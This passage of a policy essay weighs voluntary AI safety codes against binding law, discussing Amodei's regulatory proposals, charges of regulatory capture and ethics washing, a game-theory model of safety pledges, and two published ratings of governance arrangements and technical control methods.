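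He has a point about fixed thresholds. The experts who wrote the EU code's safety rules expected hundreds of models to exceed the same threshold within a few years. A revenue limit like California's protects small companies better, but it exempts a start-up with a dangerous model. Codes can favour large firms too, since the companies with the most staff and influence usually write them. The chief executive of Meta, for example, drafted the White House accord.

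### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In his November 30 essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

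Other companies have asked for limits too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on the same day. They may still disagree on the details. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. In September he had already dismissed alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

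The charge of self-interest fits some of the proposals better than others. Anthropic already has METR's staff working inside it, so a duty to admit evaluators would change little for Anthropic and would make its rivals do the same. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply to whichever company had the strongest new model, which may well be Anthropic, and competitors could narrow the gap during the wait. Anthropic does have a selfish reason to want a law that lets the government block models, because officials have already withdrawn two of its models without one, and a statute might at least set out the grounds. But a rule that suits Anthropic can still reduce the risk to everyone else. Sacks's complaint about the threshold is more useful than his complaint about motives, because Congress could respond by changing the number.

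Capture is at least as serious a problem for voluntary codes as for binding law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that when companies write and apply their own rules, there is "no external apparatus to capture in the first place".

Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the leading companies should go ahead and slow down, and stop pretending they needed permission. House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said that AI companies, not Congress, were responsible for making the technology safe. Neither addresses the disadvantage a company faces if it slows down alone, and only a rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage.

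Congress may soon take up the question. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance to pass a modest law.

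### The case for law

The simplest argument for binding law is that companies have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models. A company that finds its model too dangerous to sell loses the money it spent on it, and perhaps its lead over competitors. Defenders of voluntary codes reply that outside evaluators can correct for this, but a company that invites evaluators by choice can stop inviting them.

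Law does not automatically remove the conflict. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's example, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation criticised the agency for delegating too much. AI regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Herbosch writes that OpenAI did not send the EU's AI Office a report of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. Part of the problem may be that companies cannot tell exactly which incidents the Act requires them to report.

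Free riding is a stronger argument for binding law, because a law also binds companies that would refuse to join a voluntary code. Neither a law nor a code offers much protection against a developer abroad that publishes its model for anyone to download.

Supporters of binding law also argue that it has more public legitimacy. The people who would suffer in an epidemic or a cyberattack had no vote on the thresholds that companies chose, but they can vote out legislators who set bad ones. In practice, codes and laws differ less than this argument suggests. Thirteen appointed experts wrote the EU's code, and California's law lets companies set their own thresholds. The Trump administration's secret process for reviewing models involves the government but gives the public almost nothing to judge.

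Laws usually last longer than promises. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two and a half years after making it, without approval from anyone outside the company. A legislature has to debate and vote before it repeals a legal duty. But this also makes bad rules harder to remove, and political support for a law can fade too. The EU, for example, postponed some of its rules for high-risk systems before they applied.

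Governments without a suitable law often apply old ones beyond their original purpose. American officials have used export control, consumer protection and public nuisance laws against AI companies. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares this to the quick fixes that programmers pile on top of bad code until they can no longer add anything. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to pass laws suited to the technology and create an expert agency. Such laws would give companies clearer duties, but the EU's experience suggests that the agency would have difficulty finding enough qualified staff.

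Critics also accuse companies of "ethics washing", or using ethical promises to avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 about the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which he had helped write. His task was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the final text listed them only as "critical concerns".

To prove an accusation of ethics washing, critics must show that a weak promise displaced a stronger rule. The American code on mobile phone bills did displace a rule, but customers still got their alerts, so the public lost little. No federal AI law followed the 2023 White House commitments, but Congress often fails to legislate even when there is no voluntary code. The events of September 2026 are more suggestive, because six companies signed an accord to police themselves sixteen days after Johnson argued that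 companies should be responsible for safety. That sequence is consistent with ethics washing, but it does not show what the signatories intended.

Some evidence points the other way. California turned companies' frameworks into legal duties, so in that case the promises made a law easier to write. Anthropic has adopted voluntary measures while asking Congress to make similar ones compulsory. One way to tell the two kinds of promise apart is to watch how a company responds when a legislature proposes to enforce its promises.

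### When pledges work better than punishing everyone

The two-team race model by Han and colleagues is the most developed theoretical argument for voluntary commitments. In its main example, the prize is worth 10,000, a safe team needs 100 steps to reach it, and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast. At every step, the teams also split a market income of 4 in proportion to their speeds, and a safe team pays 1 for its precautions.

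Suppose there is a 60% risk that a disaster wipes out an unsafe team's gains. An unsafe team racing a safe one earns 150 a step from the prize and 2.4 from the market, and keeps this 40% of the time, so it expects 0.4 × 152.4, or about 61. Two safe teams share the prize and earn 50 + 2 − 1 = 51 each. The full results per step, with team A's first, are:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
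| **A is safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 61 |
| **A is unsafe** | 61, 0.6 | 30.8, 30.8 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both teams end up with 30.8 when they could have had 51.

Once the researchers allow pledges, some teams sign and comply, some sign and cheat, and some refuse to sign. One type signs, complies and punishes cheats, but develops unsafely if its rival will not sign. Against this type, a team therefore gets a payoff of 30.8 if it refuses to sign, compared with 51, minus any payoff it gives up to make the pledge, if it signs and complies. In a simulated population of 100 teams that tend to copy more successful teams, this type dominates at moderate levels of risk.

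In the main example, punishment slows a team caught cheating from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. Punishing also slows the team that does it, from 1 to 0.7 in one case and to a standstill in the other. Some cheats survive in the second case.

The alternative in the model is to punish every unsafe team, whether or not it pledged. Pledges do better in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment is easy to impose and severe, punishing every unsafe team discourages fast development that would have benefited both teams. Under a pledge system, a team that openly refuses to pledge can still develop fast. When the risk is moderate and punishment is inefficient, pledges produce more safety than punishment alone. At high risk, teams choose safety under either system.

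The low-risk result assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it, an assumption that does not suit catastrophic risks. At a 20% risk, two unsafe teams together expect to earn 123.2 and two safe teams earn 102, so racing appears to be worth an extra 21.2. But if a disaster also caused outsiders a loss of 106 (21.2 ÷ 0.2), that advantage would disappear. This loss is only slightly more than the two safe teams' combined earnings, and a pandemic would cost the world far more than two AI companies earn. When outsiders' losses are included, punishing all unsafe development at that level of risk may be the right policy.

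The pledges in the model are also only partly voluntary. Teams can refuse to sign, but those that sign are penalized for cheating, and Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to enforce the agreement. Of the codes in the table, the White House accord lets companies choose whether to sign but has no penalty for breaking it, while the EU's Act has penalties, but a company that refuses to sign still has to meet its duties. The model is therefore better evidence for enforceable contracts between developers, which hardly exist, than for the codes companies have signed.

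Teams in the model learn by copying successful teams. This would be a bad way to learn about rare disasters, because a company that skips its tests and gets lucky would seem worth copying. The game also has only two players, and the researchers left pledges among larger groups to future work. With six signatories, one refusal could void the pledge or leave the others at a disadvantage.

Finally, real laws can do more than punish everyone who moves fast. Han and colleagues note that a vaccine developer cannot profit from its vaccine until the authorities approve it, whereas an AI company can usually release its product without approval. Requiring approval would remove much of the reward for cutting corners, but the researchers did not compare pledges with such a requirement.

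### Two attempts to rate the alternatives

Tony Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, using six criteria from political theory, and rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Four of the six arrangements are most relevant to the choice between codes and law.

| Criterion | Companies' voluntary commitments | Britain's AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | US regulation of AI medical devices |
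|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: could those affected accept the reasons for decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: can an independent body demand answers and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: can an outsider correct or stop the system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination: can affected people challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
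| Subsidiarity: do decisions happen at the right level? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does oversight survive if one part fails? | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

Voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four criteria, partly because of how the criteria are defined. For example, an arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors exercise something like government power without democratic approval, as they do in almost any self-regulation of a dangerous technology. The ratings are also based on how institutions are designed, so they do not show which arrangement has prevented more harm.

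Rost made all 36 ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. He lists three ratings as borderline, two for the EU and one for the voluntary commitments, and admits elsewhere that a reviewer could also mark the companies as failing on corrigibility. His corrigibility rating for the British institute looks too harsh, because he defines "strained" to include correction through voluntary compliance, which is how the institute works.

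The voluntary commitments also cover the most capable AI systems and are among the newest arrangements, while the American medical regulator has had more than a century of practice. Rost accepts that he cannot separate the effect of a weak institution from that of a more powerful technology using six cases. He also rated the EU's law before the Commission could enforce the law's rules on general-purpose models, and he rated the companies before the White House accord and the latest agreements with evaluators.

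*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, rates 20 technical methods of controlling AI models in use, such as filtering their answers or checking customers' identities, by how useful each would be under four kinds of governance. A method is a "lever" if it is central to that kind of governance, "supporting" if it adds protection, "irrelevant" if it serves no purpose there, and "blocked" if it cannot operate.

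| | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| International agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Rules set by cloud platforms | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation again ranked last. The only method it could advance was keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring, which Ansari thinks companies can agree on more easily than a legislature can define. The three blocked methods all need an independent body to vouch for them, and self-regulation as Ansari defines it has no such body.

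Private companies received the highest score. A cloud platform can meter, filter or cut off every request that passes through its computers, and needs no statute to do so. These ratings therefore depend more on the power to stop someone than on whether a government holds that power. The platform loses this power when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Only one of the 20 methods, reporting the results of capability evaluations, directly concerns testing models for danger. Ansari rated it as supporting under both national law and self-regulation, and as a lever only under an international agreement, where countries could set up a shared body to verify the results.

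A second person rated how ready seven of the 20 methods are for use. They agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two. But the 80 ratings used to compare laws, codes and platforms are Ansari's judgement alone.
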